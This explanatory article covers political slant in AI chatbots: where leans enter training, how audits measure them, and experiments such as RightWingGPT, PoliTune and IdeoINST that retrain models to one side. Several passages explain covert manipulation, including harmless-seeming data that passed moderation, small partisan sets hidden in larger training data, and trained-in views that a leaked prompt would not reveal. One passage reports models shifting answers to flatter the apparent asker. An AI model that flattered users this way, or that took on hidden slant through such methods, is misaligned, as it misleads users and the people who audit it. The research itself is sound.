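# AI chatbots slanted on purpose: who wants them, how they are built, and what they do to users

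## What deliberate slant is, and how it differs from an inherited lean

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok answer questions in ordinary language. Each is built on a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word. People also use chatbots for political information, though estimates of how many vary widely. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a Princeton University audit by the Algorithms+Elections Project, cites one survey in which 8% of American adults had used AI for election information and another in which 40% had. A chatbot has a political slant when its answers consistently favour one side of a political dispute. Researchers have measured slant in chatbots since about the start of 2023, and most have found that the leading models lean left by American standards.

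An inherited lean is one whose direction nobody chose. It can come from the training text, from the people who rate a model's answers or from safety rules. Deliberate slant is there because an owner, a company with a partisan audience, a government or an outside campaign wanted it. The two differ in how they arise, but the chatbot's answers can look alike.

### Where a lean can enter

Companies build a chatbot in stages, and a lean can arise at any of them, by accident or by design.

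In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model practises predicting the next word across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. If that text contains more of one side's arguments, the model absorbs more of them. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training data of three open models and had other language models sort the documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. In the four pretraining collections, left-leaning documents were between 1.66 and 2.55 times as common as right-leaning ones, although only about one document in twenty leaned either way. They also compared the documents' stances on eight policy issues with the stances in the models' answers, and found an average correlation of 0.88. Ceron and colleagues point out that this correlation cannot show that the text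 caused the answers. To produce a lean on purpose at this stage, a company would add or remove sources. Routine cleaning does not seem to be enough to change the direction of the lean, since the collections were filtered to different degrees and still lean the same way on all eight issues.

The next stage is fine-tuning, which changes how the model answers by training it further on a smaller, sometimes very small, set of chosen examples. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 questions and answers about economics, written in dry academic prose from a free-market standpoint, with no mention of parties or politicians. The model moved to the right on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste, none of which appeared in the examples. A left-leaning set moved it left. Training on answers to 100 questions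 about music that favoured country over pop and hip-hop also had an effect. On prompts that probe for hard-right views, a judge model rated the retrained model's extremity at 0.65 out of 1, compared with 0.09 for the original. All of these datasets passed OpenAI's moderation screening. A firm could therefore tilt its model without noticing, and someone could tilt it deliberately with material that looks harmless.

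In preference training, the model learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. The marks come from raters hired by the company or from a reward model, a second model trained to predict such judgements. Raters may favour answers that sound like their own politics without being asked to. According to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), a reward model also has its own lean, because it starts from a pretrained model and carries that model's values into its scores. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) attributes the lean to the training goals themselves, arguing that the usual goals, "helpful, honest and harmless", correlate strongly with left-leaning principles.

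That last argument is conceptual, and it fits poorly with what Tam (2026) observed in one small model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, in *The Neutral Mask*. She gave the model the same 84 unfinished sentences before and after the training that follows pretraining. Before that training, it continued "Medicare for All would" with a prediction of disaster, and completed a sentence on abortion access by calling access a right. Afterwards it gave neutral overviews of both subjects, so the later training had moved answers from both sides towards the middle. A company that wanted slanted answers instead would tell its raters which side's answers to prefer.

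After training, the company can still steer the model with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before each conversation and that users usually do not see. This is the easiest place to choose a lean because it requires no training. Gab, a right-wing social media site, wrote a viewpoint into the instructions for its chatbot Arya. But an instruction with no political content can also shift the answers. A length limit, for instance, leaves less room for the other side of an argument.

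Many chatbots also use retrieval, which means they look up web pages and write answers from them. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) explains that a model's training ends well before polling day, so anything current about a race has to come from retrieval. The pages can carry a lean that the model would not otherwise show. In October 2026 Convovo, a research studio under the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models to name a candidate in nearly 500 American races. Among other pages, Grok's searches brought up a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). When Convovo switched search off and listed the candidates' names and parties in the question, Grok refused all three times in 441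 of 479 races, according to the Taiwanese reporter 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*. Because Convovo changed both the search setting and the question, the test cannot isolate the effect of the pages. People at the company running a chatbot can introduce a lean at this stage by ranking or excluding sources, and outsiders can do so by planting pages.

Last, an output filter may block or replace an answer before the user sees it. A filter tuned to catch hateful language may block more of one side's ordinary arguments by mistake. The slant is clearly deliberate if the filter's makers are working from a government's list of forbidden subjects. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a filter or an earlier stage affected an answer. For example, the ChatGPT and Grok apps declined Convovo's question, but the models behind them answered it through the API, the interface that software developers use. A filter,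 a system prompt or some other setting could explain the difference.

### Three questions and three hard cases

A chatbot's slant is deliberate when someone both chose its direction and acted to produce it. The slant is equally deliberate whether or not users are told about it, but disclosure separates a chatbot that a company openly sells as conservative from one that follows hidden instructions to argue for a position.

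If a company knows that its model leans and leaves it alone, it has neither chosen a direction nor acted, so by the definition the lean is still inherited. Companies can hardly claim not to know. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* reproduces a statement in which Meta wrote of the leading models that "they historically have leaned left". The case is less clear if the company has tested a remedy and shelved it because it likes where the model stands. It has then chosen a direction, and keeping the model unchanged starts to look like an act. A company that pushes a left-leaning model towards the middle is easier to classify. It acts in a definite direction, but it produces slant only if the result favours a side. People will disagree about where the middle is, and many scholars doubt that a neutral position exists at all.

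A safety rule with a political side effect is harder to classify. In 2024 Google's Gemini generated images of Black Nazis. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes this as an accident in "a botched attempt at racial inclusivity". Google acted with a purpose, but whether it chose a political direction depends on how one describes that purpose. If the aim was to show people of different races in pictures, the offence to conservatives was a side effect and the slant was not deliberate. A critic can answer that racial inclusivity is one side's cause in American politics, so whoever writes it into a product has picked a side. The definition does not settle the disagreement, but it makes clear that the two sides differ over what Google chose, and both can accept that Google did not want absurd pictures.

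The remaining case is a viewpoint that the user asked for. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that models largely comply when told to argue for or against a proposal. This is not slant, because the next user can ask for the opposite and get it. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) likewise counts one-sided coverage as bias only if the user has not requested it.

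Personalisation becomes a problem when a chatbot guesses which slant a user wants. Just before the 2026 midterms, the Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 ChatGPT users put the same election questions to their own accounts, with the memory of past conversations switched on and off. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, a small shift relative to how widely the answers differed. These users had not asked for the shift. It doesn't favour one party overall, so it is not deliberate slant as long as nobody at the company picks a side for everyone. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described personalisation as the solution to people meaning different things by "neutral".

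### The Washington Post test

The best-known recent measurement of chatbots' politics is a Washington Post investigation, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), which put political questions to six models in June 2026. The questions came from researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, who had earlier shown chatbot answers to about 10,000 Americans and asked how slanted they seemed. The Post reached each model through the API, without personalisation, and used a system prompt to limit answers to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level. A reporter marked by hand whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* identifies the exact models, and Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* gives the full breakdown.

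| Model | Only left-leaning | Only right-leaning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% |

The Post asked every question five times and found the shares fairly stable, so the pattern was not due to chance wording in a single run. OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers, and Anthropic objected that the test did not resemble how most people use Claude.

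*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?* supports this objection. It first repeated the test with the Post's prompt and got similar figures. Without the 30-word limit, GPT-5.5's share of left-only answers fell to 62%, and without any system prompt, it fell to 34%. Claude's share fell from 38% to 16.7% and then to 9.3%. Some questions also offered a "right-leaning" answer that few conservatives hold, such as that the United States should conquer territory for its resources. With those questions also removed, GPT-5.5 gave left-only answers 15.8% of the time and Claude never did.

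A milder lean remained. When the essay's judge models looked for any preference between the two sides, however slight, they found a leftward one in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's. The Post's figures are better evidence of which argument these models choose when they have room for only one than of how one-sided they are in conversation. They also describe particular versions, and newer models have since come out, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7, the two in Convovo's test.

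### Political orientation tests

Most earlier measurements used a political orientation test, a questionnaire that places whoever answers it on a political scale. The favourite is the Political Compass Test, which Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, describe in detail. It consists of 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". For each one the respondent picks from "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree"; there is no neutral option. The test then turns the answers into two coordinates, one running from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. Each coordinate is a weighted sum,

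C = w₁(a₁) + w₂(a₂) + … + w₆₂(a₆₂),

where aᵢ is the answer to proposition i and wᵢ(aᵢ) is the number of points that the answer adds or subtracts on that axis. The weights are far from equal. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that moving from one extreme answer to the other shifts the result by 1.11 points on average for an economic item and by 0.47 for a social one. A change of mind on a few economic propositions can thus move a model a long way.

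Such tests nearly always place models in the libertarian-left quadrant. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) cites an audit of 26 models on three questionnaires, in which 96.3% of the placements fell there. (An audit is a systematic test by people outside the company that runs the chatbot.) It is less clear what such a placement means, partly because of the tests' format.

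A model gets no credit for laying out both sides. When Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the propositions and the four options without insisting on a choice, four of the models never picked an option, and even the most compliant model failed to pick one for about a quarter of the propositions. Researchers usually deal with this by ordering the model to choose. Röttger and colleagues went as far as adding "or I will lose my job", which made some models comply and others stop answering. Tam suspects that the measured left lean may be partly a product of this format, because her Llama model gave balanced answers whenever it was allowed to. Forced answers show which way a model leans when it has to choose, but they are a poor guide to how it answers otherwise.

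The answers can be unstable too. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion on the propositions, instead of asking how it "perceives" them, moved its coordinates from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4), further left and more libertarian. *Navigating the digital spectrum* separates two sources of such variation. If s is the wording of the prompt, then

Var(C) = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s]).

The first term measures how much the result varies when the wording stays fixed, which happens because models choose their words partly at random. The second measures how much the average result changes from one wording to another. If the second term is large, the result depends partly on the tester's phrasing.

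Newer models seem less affected by rewording. Antipov (2026), in *Левые, либертарианцы, противники евгеники*, reports a test in which 16 leading models answered one questionnaire dozens of times. Changes of order and phrasing made almost no difference, and 15 of the 16 stayed on the libertarian left. Answers depend much more on who appears to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 of the most partisan items from American opinion surveys. With no introduction, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of the items. When the asker added one sentence claiming to be a conservative Republican, the share fell to between 14% and 43%. Claiming to be a progressive Democrat changed the answers far less, perhaps because they were already near that end of the scale. When asked what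 answer the anonymous questioner wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic one 75% of the time. A questionnaire score therefore partly reflects who the model assumes is testing it, and most models assumed the tester was an academic or a pollster.

People also rarely ask a chatbot whether it agrees with 62 propositions. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) makes this criticism of surveys in general, and more realistic tests give mixed results. The Chalmers researchers had six models write 148,000 texts on Swedish political issues, from analyses to social media posts. Five of the models ended up near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok deviated markedly on migration, crime and gender. However, a text that seems moderate in Sweden may seem left-wing in the United States.

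*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) scored eight models from −100 (right) to +100 (left) in role-play scenarios, such as a dispute over a union at work. Seven averaged between about +25 and +39. Grok averaged −7.8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that this is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The models that judged the answers also gave +15.5 to a deliberately balanced control answer, so zero on this scale is not neutral, and the seven are closer to balance than their scores suggest. The inherited lean looks real across methods, but its size depends heavily on the method.

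Different ways of testing a chatbot's political lean can give very different results. When Convovo's election test forced models to name a candidate, GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in about 97% of the answers that picked a major party, and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in about 92%. In the same season, the Algorithms+Elections Project used ordinary users' ChatGPT accounts to ask for voting advice, and its judges found an outright recommendation in 2 of 576 answers. OpenAI told Convovo that the API does not reflect what people experience in ChatGPT; *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) prints the reply in full. Parikh answered that simple prompts could get the consumer apps to make much the same recommendations.

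### What can show intent

Even if a method had none of these faults and showed a model leaning firmly left, it would not show that anyone wanted the lean. The web text, the raters' tastes, the goal of harmlessness and the politics of the apparent questioner could each have produced the same score. Törnberg and Schimmel note that people nevertheless often read a measured left lean as evidence that developers put their own politics into the model. The experiments of Graham and colleagues further weaken that inference, since a company that had trained its model only on sober business advice could end up with what looks like a coherent ideology.

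People can also miss a deliberate slant if they judge a chatbot only by its answers. Gab advertises Arya as "built with Christian values and conservative principles", yet half of its answers in the Post test were exclusively left-leaning. Someone who saw only those answers would have grouped Arya with Claude and DeepSeek, and missed that it was the most openly partisan project of the six.

Sometimes a chatbot's answers give reason to suspect deliberate slant. In the Post test, Grok leaned left on many subjects but took an exclusively right-leaning position on transgender rights, in line with the public views of its owner, Elon Musk. The Decoder concludes that somebody probably intervened on that topic. This is a fair guess, based as much on Musk's known opinions as on Grok's answer. Moa Johansson, one of the Chalmers researchers, likewise connects Grok's Swedish texts with Musk's statement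 that he wants the model closer to his own views.

Evidence of intent has to come from people and documents. A system prompt is the most direct kind, because it records which way the developer wanted the chatbot to lean and that the developer acted on it. It may not describe how the chatbot actually answers, though. One version of Grok's prompt, which Khetan and Khetan quote, specified a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint". Training guides, which tell raters or fine-tuners what a good answer looks like, can reveal a choice that never appears in a prompt. Public statements are easier to find but less reliable, because companies have commercial reasons to make them. Gab has a reason to sound conservative, and OpenAI has one to declare, as it does, that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction". A law can show that a state chose a direction and required companies to follow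 it, but only testing can show whether they did. Where none of this is public, repeated audits can still date a sudden change in a chatbot's answers, so investigators know when to look for a decision, though not who made it.

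## RightWingGPT: retraining a model to take one side

David Rozado clearly slanted RightWingGPT on purpose, since he published a list of the views he wanted it to express. Rozado, an associate professor at Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand, had given ChatGPT 15 political orientation tests soon after its release, and 14 of them placed it on the left. In early 2023 he retrained Davinci, a closely related OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family, to lean right. He reported the result in *Danger in the Machine* (2023), a brief for the Manhattan Institute, an American free-market think tank.

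According to Slashdot's *Researcher Builds RightWingGPT to Highlight Potential Bias in AI Systems*, he wanted to warn about bias and show how easily political groups and companies could shape AI for their own ends. He was not trying to launch a conservative product. He let The New York Times try the model but never released it to the public.

The list of views included support for the traditional family and Christian values, low taxes, light regulation, bigger defence budgets and patriotism. It also included a willingness to give up some civil liberties for protection from crime and terrorism, which fits poorly with small government. This is partly because of how Rozado chose the model's position on the two-axis political chart. In a blog post quoted in *RightWingGPT*, on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, he explains that he wanted a rough mirror image of ChatGPT, reflected across the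 diagonal y = −x. That reflection moves (x, y) to (−y, −x), so a model on the libertarian left at (−4, −5) would land on the authoritarian right at (5, 4). ChatGPT's scores therefore helped determine which views counted as right-wing.

Rozado started his training data with 354 right-leaning answers to questions from political orientation tests and added longer answers to open questions. He curated them by hand and drew on conservative and free-market thinkers such as Thomas Sowell, Milton Friedman and Roger Scruton. The brief gives the number of longer answers as 224, but the blog post, as quoted in the forum thread *The Crazy Years*, gives 489. The brief came out about a month later, so its figure may be a correction, or the two may describe different versions of the data. Either way, he began with fewer than 850 answers. He then had another OpenAI model reword the material, which brought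 the total to 5,282 question-and-answer pairs. Training on many wordings of the same opinion makes a model less likely to learn only particular sentences.

The computing for all the trials, training and testing cost less than $300. Rozado then gave the model tests that he had not used in training, including the Political Compass Test, and it consistently came out right of centre. New tests matter because a model could do well on the old ones by repeating memorised answers, but they are still fairly easy to pass, since most such questionnaires ask about the same issues. Rozado also invited some people to a private demonstration, and they all agreed that the model's longer answers leaned right.

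### How fine-tuning changes a model

A language model writes one token, which is a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

To fine-tune a model, a developer supplies a question x and the answer y that the model should learn to give, made up of the tokens y₁ to y_T. The training program looks up the probability that the model currently assigns to each token of that answer, given the question and the tokens before it. It combines these into a single number, the loss:

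L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)]

The loss is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities, with the sign reversed. It is zero if the model is certain to give the wanted answer, and it rises as that answer becomes less likely. The program then works out how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this for each batch of examples. A full pass through the examples is called an epoch.

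Suppose the question is "Should the city lower its sales tax?" and the wanted answer is "Yes, lower it", counted here as three tokens. If the model gives the tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the probability of the whole answer is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the loss is −log 0.08 = 2.53. If training raises the three probabilities to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, the loss falls to 0.97 and the answer's probability rises to 0.378, so the model gives this answer about 38% of the time instead of 8%.

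The model's political slant comes entirely from the choice of answers used to train it. The formula has no political content, and a company could use it to teach a model to write recipes.

### Preference training

RightWingGPT learned only from answers to imitate. Preference training also shows the model an answer to avoid. One common method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns straight from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Each example consists of a question x, a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋. The program keeps a frozen copy of the original model for reference. If p is the probability under the model in training and p₀ the probability under the frozen copy, then

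L = −log σ( β [ log( p(y₊ | x) / p₀(y₊ | x) ) − log( p(y₋ | x) / p₀(y₋ | x) ) ] ),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The first logarithm measures how much likelier the preferred answer has become since training began, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. The loss falls as the gap between them grows.

In the tax example, suppose the preferred answer is "Yes, lower it", with an original probability of 0.08, and the rejected answer is "No, keep it", with 0.32. The two models are identical at the start, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. If training then raises the preferred answer to 0.24 and lowers the rejected one to 0.08, the first ratio is 3 and the second is 1/4. The expression in square brackets is then log 3 − log ¼ = log 12 = 2.48. With β = 0.1, σ(0.248) = 0.562 and the loss is 0.577.

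The model has gone from favouring "No" by four to one to favouring "Yes" by three to one, yet the loss has barely dropped because β is small. A small β means that training keeps pushing the two answers apart for a long time. With β = 0.5, the same change would already have brought the loss down to 0.25, the push would fade sooner, and the model would stay closer to the original. Swapping the labels on every pair would train the opposite lean with the same questions and code.

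Activation steering can shift a model's answers without retraining it. As the model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, that can be written as a vector h. In one common method, a developer runs left-leaning and right-leaning texts through the model, averages the activations for each group and takes the difference, d. While the model is answering a user, the developer replaces h with h + αd at a chosen layer. The number α sets the strength of the push, and changing its sign reverses the direction. This requires access to the model's internals, which the company running the model has, as does anyone who has downloaded an open model. Rozado could not have used this method because he worked through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which does not give that access.

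### LeftWingGPT and DepolarizingGPT

One right-wing model was not enough to tell whether the method works equally well in other directions. For *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) therefore built three models from the newer GPT-3.5 Turbo, training each with two passes through its training set.

| Model | Main human-written sources | Pieces of text | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeftWingGPT | The Atlantic, The New Yorker, books by Bill McKibben and Joseph Stiglitz | 34,434 | 7.6 million |
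| RightWingGPT | National Review, The American Conservative, books by Roger Scruton and Thomas Sowell | 31,848 | 6.8 million |
| DepolarizingGPT | The Institute for Cultural Evolution (a think tank), Steve McIntosh's *Developmental Politics* | 14,293 | 17.1 million |

He also had GPT-3.5 Turbo write answers with the intended viewpoint for each set, then used them to retrain the same model. Training the two partisan models cost about $2,000 in total, according to *How Chatbots became Political*. This time Rozado put all three models online for anyone to try.

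On the political orientation tests, LeftWingGPT moved left, RightWingGPT moved right and DepolarizingGPT scored closer to the centre. Rozado warns that a model can score near the centre by giving moderate answers on most subjects, as DepolarizingGPT seems to, or by giving left-wing and right-wing answers that cancel out. He found the second pattern in base models, which have only been pretrained. Their answers were often incoherent, and their scores were hard to tell apart from those of a program choosing answers at random.

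*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) later examined how models write when they aren't made to pick an option. Rozado had many models, including LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT, write policy recommendations and comments on public figures. He then checked whether their vocabulary was closer to that of Democrats or Republicans in Congress, which side their recommendations favoured and how warmly they wrote about politicians from each party. The recommendations and comments from LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT mostly matched their intended politics, but their vocabulary matched less well. LeftWingGPT used far more Democratic phrases than Republican ones, while RightWingGPT used only slightly more Republican phrases, so an outsider who searched only for party phrases could easily have missed its lean. Rozado suggests that Democratic phrases such as "gun violence" may be more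 common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "balanced budget", though he calls this speculative.

Rozado warned in his 2024 paper against reading these results as evidence that companies add such leans on purpose. Only the chatbots in his tests showed a lean, not the base models, so it seemed to come from the later stages of training, but he considered the base models' answers too muddled to settle the matter. In his 2025 report, he found a mild left lean in base models on the three measures that did not use questionnaires. Ceron and colleagues saw something similar when they compared versions of one open model, OLMo 3, from different points in its training. All the versions leaned the same way on policy and differed only in strength, so the later stages did not create the direction of that model's lean.

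### PoliTune: social media posts as training material

Rozado relied on magazines, books and hand-picked answers. In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) used social media, which is rougher and more plentiful. They took posts from Truth Social, a platform popular with conservatives, to train a right-leaning model, and used Democratic-leaning Reddit forums to train a left-leaning one. They retrained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, two small open models that anyone can download.

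A model trained on the raw posts as plain text learned to write more posts, and its position on the Political Compass Test did not move efficiently in the intended direction. The researchers therefore used a larger model, Llama 3 70B, for most of the data preparation. It rated how clearly each post expressed the intended ideology on a scale from 0 to 3, and the researchers discarded the unsuitable posts. Llama then wrote a question that each remaining post could plausibly answer. This produced 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning examples, and training on them moved the models towards the intended side.

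But the models also wrote like social media users. One answered a question about inflation and unemployment with two short, blunt sentences in lower case. The left-trained Mistral model described itself as "a libertarian" and ended its answer with a stray "can't afford it". For a second version, the researchers had Llama 3 70B write polished answers for and against the target ideology, and used 2,800 right-leaning and 2,300 left-leaning pairs for DPO. This version's answers were longer, more coherent and more consistent in their politics.

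The pairs also covered which sources to trust. In one pair, the question was how the model makes sure its sources are credible. The preferred answer for the right-leaning model listed the Heritage Foundation, the Cato Institute, Fox News and Breitbart, while the rejected one listed the New York Times, the Washington Post and the BBC. A model trained this way learns to favour certain sources as well as certain opinions, and that could slant its answers on subjects outside the training set.

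Sherief Reda, one of the researchers, says in Brown University's *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned* (2024) that the team wanted to see if someone could override millions of dollars' worth of work in "about a day on a laptop computer". PoliTune's training ran on a single NVIDIA A40, a data-centre graphics card but still modest equipment. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, kept the hardware requirements down. It freezes each large weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, so that the model uses W + (a/r)BA instead of W. Here r is the width of the thin matrices (16 in PoliTune) and a is a scaling factor (32). If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights, while A and B together contain 131,072, less than 1% as many.

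There is less evidence on how far the models moved than on cost. Agiza and colleagues present their results mainly as charts, and for one of their two measures, GPT-4 scored answers to only five prompts, one of which is printed twice in the paper. The results show the direction of the change but give little idea of how the models would behave across a wide range of subjects.

### How a lean spreads from one topic to others

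In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) tested that breadth directly. They built IdeoINST, a dataset of about 6,000 questions on six topics: guns and crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science. GPT-4 generated the questions from Pew Research Center survey items and wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each. The researchers told it to keep the answers under 100 words and never to name a political side.

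The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B on about 1,000 examples at a time, all from one topic and one side. They first removed any question that also touched on another of the six topics, so that a change elsewhere could not come from overlapping material. To measure the outcome, GPT-4 labelled each of the model's answers as left, right or neutral. A model's score is

S = (share of right-leaning answers) − (share of left-leaning answers),

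which runs from −1 to +1. The table gives the scores before and after training on right-leaning answers about guns and crime, calculated from the shares that Chen and colleagues report.

| Topic tested | GPT-3.5 before | GPT-3.5 after | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns and crime | −0.11 | +0.92 | −0.06 | +0.86 |
| Economy | −0.78 | +0.80 | −0.66 | +0.27 |
| Gender | −0.85 | +0.34 | −0.78 | −0.35 |
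| Immigration | −0.29 | +0.71 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Race | −0.82 | +0.63 | −0.83 | −0.02 |
| Science | −0.52 | +0.50 | 0.00 | +0.01 |

GPT-3.5 switched sides on every topic. On immigration, for instance, its share of right-leaning answers rose from 30.5% to 80.7%, although the retraining included no examples about immigration. A plausible explanation is that the model had learned in pretraining which opinions tend to go together, so changing one also changed the others.

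Llama 2 adopted right-leaning positions on guns almost as well as the other model, but the lean spread only partly to the economy, gender and race, and not at all to immigration or science. Left-leaning training spread more readily in both models, perhaps because they already leaned left. Training on a single topic is therefore not a reliable way to make a chatbot uniformly conservative.

Mildly slanted training answers were enough to shift the model. When GPT-4 graded the right-leaning answers it had written about gender, it labelled only 42.7% of them as right-leaning and most of the others as neutral. Training GPT-3.5 on these answers raised its share of right-leaning answers on the economy from 9.1% to 83.5%.

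GPT-4 both wrote the training answers and judged the results, so the retrained models might have picked up phrasing that GPT-4 recognises as partisan, without any broader change in what they argue. To check, Chen and colleagues gave the models the Political Compass propositions, which people had written, and had Claude 3 Sonnet judge the answers. Left-leaning training still moved the scores left, by 0.35 to 0.71 depending on the model and the topic. Right-leaning training moved GPT-3.5 right by 0.63 to 0.89, but Llama 2 by only 0.03 to 0.34. So neither the spread nor the difference between the models is just a result of using GPT-4 as the judge.

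Smaller amounts of partisan data also worked. Training on just 100 left-leaning examples about gender moved Llama 2 almost to the far left of the scale on race and the economy. A hundred right-leaning ones moved it clearly to the right on the same two topics but hardly at all on immigration. The researchers also mixed 1,000 partisan examples into Alpaca, a general-purpose training set of 52,000 ordinary instructions, and still saw a substantial shift. This is the most worrying result for a company that buys training data or collects it from many contributors, because a reviewer sampling the mixed set at random would find only about one partisan example in every fifty. Alpaca itself was not quite neutral, since training on it alone moved the model slightly to the left.

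Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models are easier to manipulate. Their evidence is weak because they compared only four models, and the two with the same pretraining data, both versions of Llama 2, did not differ consistently. Graham and colleagues saw a similar spread in GPT-4.1, so newer models can be susceptible too.

### Finer distinctions than left and right

A campaign or party might want a model with a more specific position than "left" or "right". In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) tried to train separate models for five American positions: progressive left, left-wing, centre, right-wing and conservative right. Neighbouring positions often share a goal but differ over how fast to pursue it or how much to compromise. In the paper's examples, the progressive left would ban fossil fuels immediately,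 while the left wing would move to renewable energy over a decade.

The researchers needed text from each position, so they collected 250,760 statements by 447 politicians from the website OnTheIssues. To place the politicians, they used a score based on which members of Congress support each other's bills. The calculation starts with a square table P, in which the entry P[i, j] counts how often member i has co-sponsored a bill introduced by member j. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the table into separate patterns:

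P = U S Vᵀ.

The first pattern mostly reflects how active each member is. The second usually corresponds to ideology, so each member's score is their position on it, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. No one has to judge the politicians' statements, but the method measures whom they work with, which can depend on party tactics as well as belief.

The researchers trained the models in two stages, first towards the broad left or right and then towards a specific position. Besides answering questions, the models practised filling gaps in party manifestos, ranking statements by how well they fit an ideology and analysing bills in Congress. Fine-tuning made all three base models tested, Phi-2, Mistral and Llama 3, significantly better at expressing the separate positions. Telling the fine-tuned models which ideology to adopt improved them only a little more. A company that had trained a viewpoint into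 its chatbot would therefore have little need to write it into the system prompt, so a leaked prompt with no politics in it would not prove that the chatbot was neutral.

### Rozado's prediction

In *Danger in the Machine* (2023), Rozado argued that openly slanted chatbots would make society more polarised. People who enjoy having their views confirmed would choose a chatbot that agreed with them, and those it annoyed would leave for one friendlier to their views. He repeated the warning in 2025, when he expected users to be more likely to divide this way as open models caught up with closed ones and fine-tuning grew cheaper.

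He also sees dangers in the opposite situation. If every leading chatbot leans the same way, he wrote in the 2025 report, opinions could become more uniform, or the public could split into people who trust AI and people who regard it as a tool of manipulation. Because he thinks variety and uniformity could both divide people, growing division would not by itself show that users had sorted themselves. In either case, he proposes a chatbot that sticks to the facts where evidence can settle a question and gives a range of legitimate views where it cannot.

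For the prediction to come true, someone has to offer slanted chatbots to the public, large numbers of people have to choose them for their politics, and using them has to harden or change those people's views. The experiments bear almost entirely on the first condition, and there only on whether such chatbots can be built. They show that retraining is cheap and needs neither a large laboratory nor much data. Running a popular service is harder. Rozado could afford to train the original RightWingGPT but not to host it for the public.

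None of these experiments asked users to choose between a chatbot that shared their politics and one that worked better. A conservative who uses ChatGPT for work may put up with its politics if the alternative writes worse code. Gab's Arya is a better test of the demand for a partisan product. The PoliTune team also had not shown that its models could change anyone's mind. Reda told Brown University in 2024 that the next step was to test whether talking to the left-leaning and right-leaning models shifted people's politics.

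## Gab's Arya: a chatbot sold to a conservative audience

The social media site Gab sells the sort of chatbot that Rozado predicted. Its founder and chief executive, Andrew Torba, began calling for one in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT. Thalen's *'Based AI'* quotes the blog post in which Torba complained that every AI system he had tried was "skewed with a liberal/globalist/talmudic/satanic worldview". He wanted an alternative that was "based", internet slang for unconcerned about offending people, and that had no filters for hate speech. A few weeks later Gab released its first AI product, an image generator, though its users seemed keener on a rival to ChatGPT.

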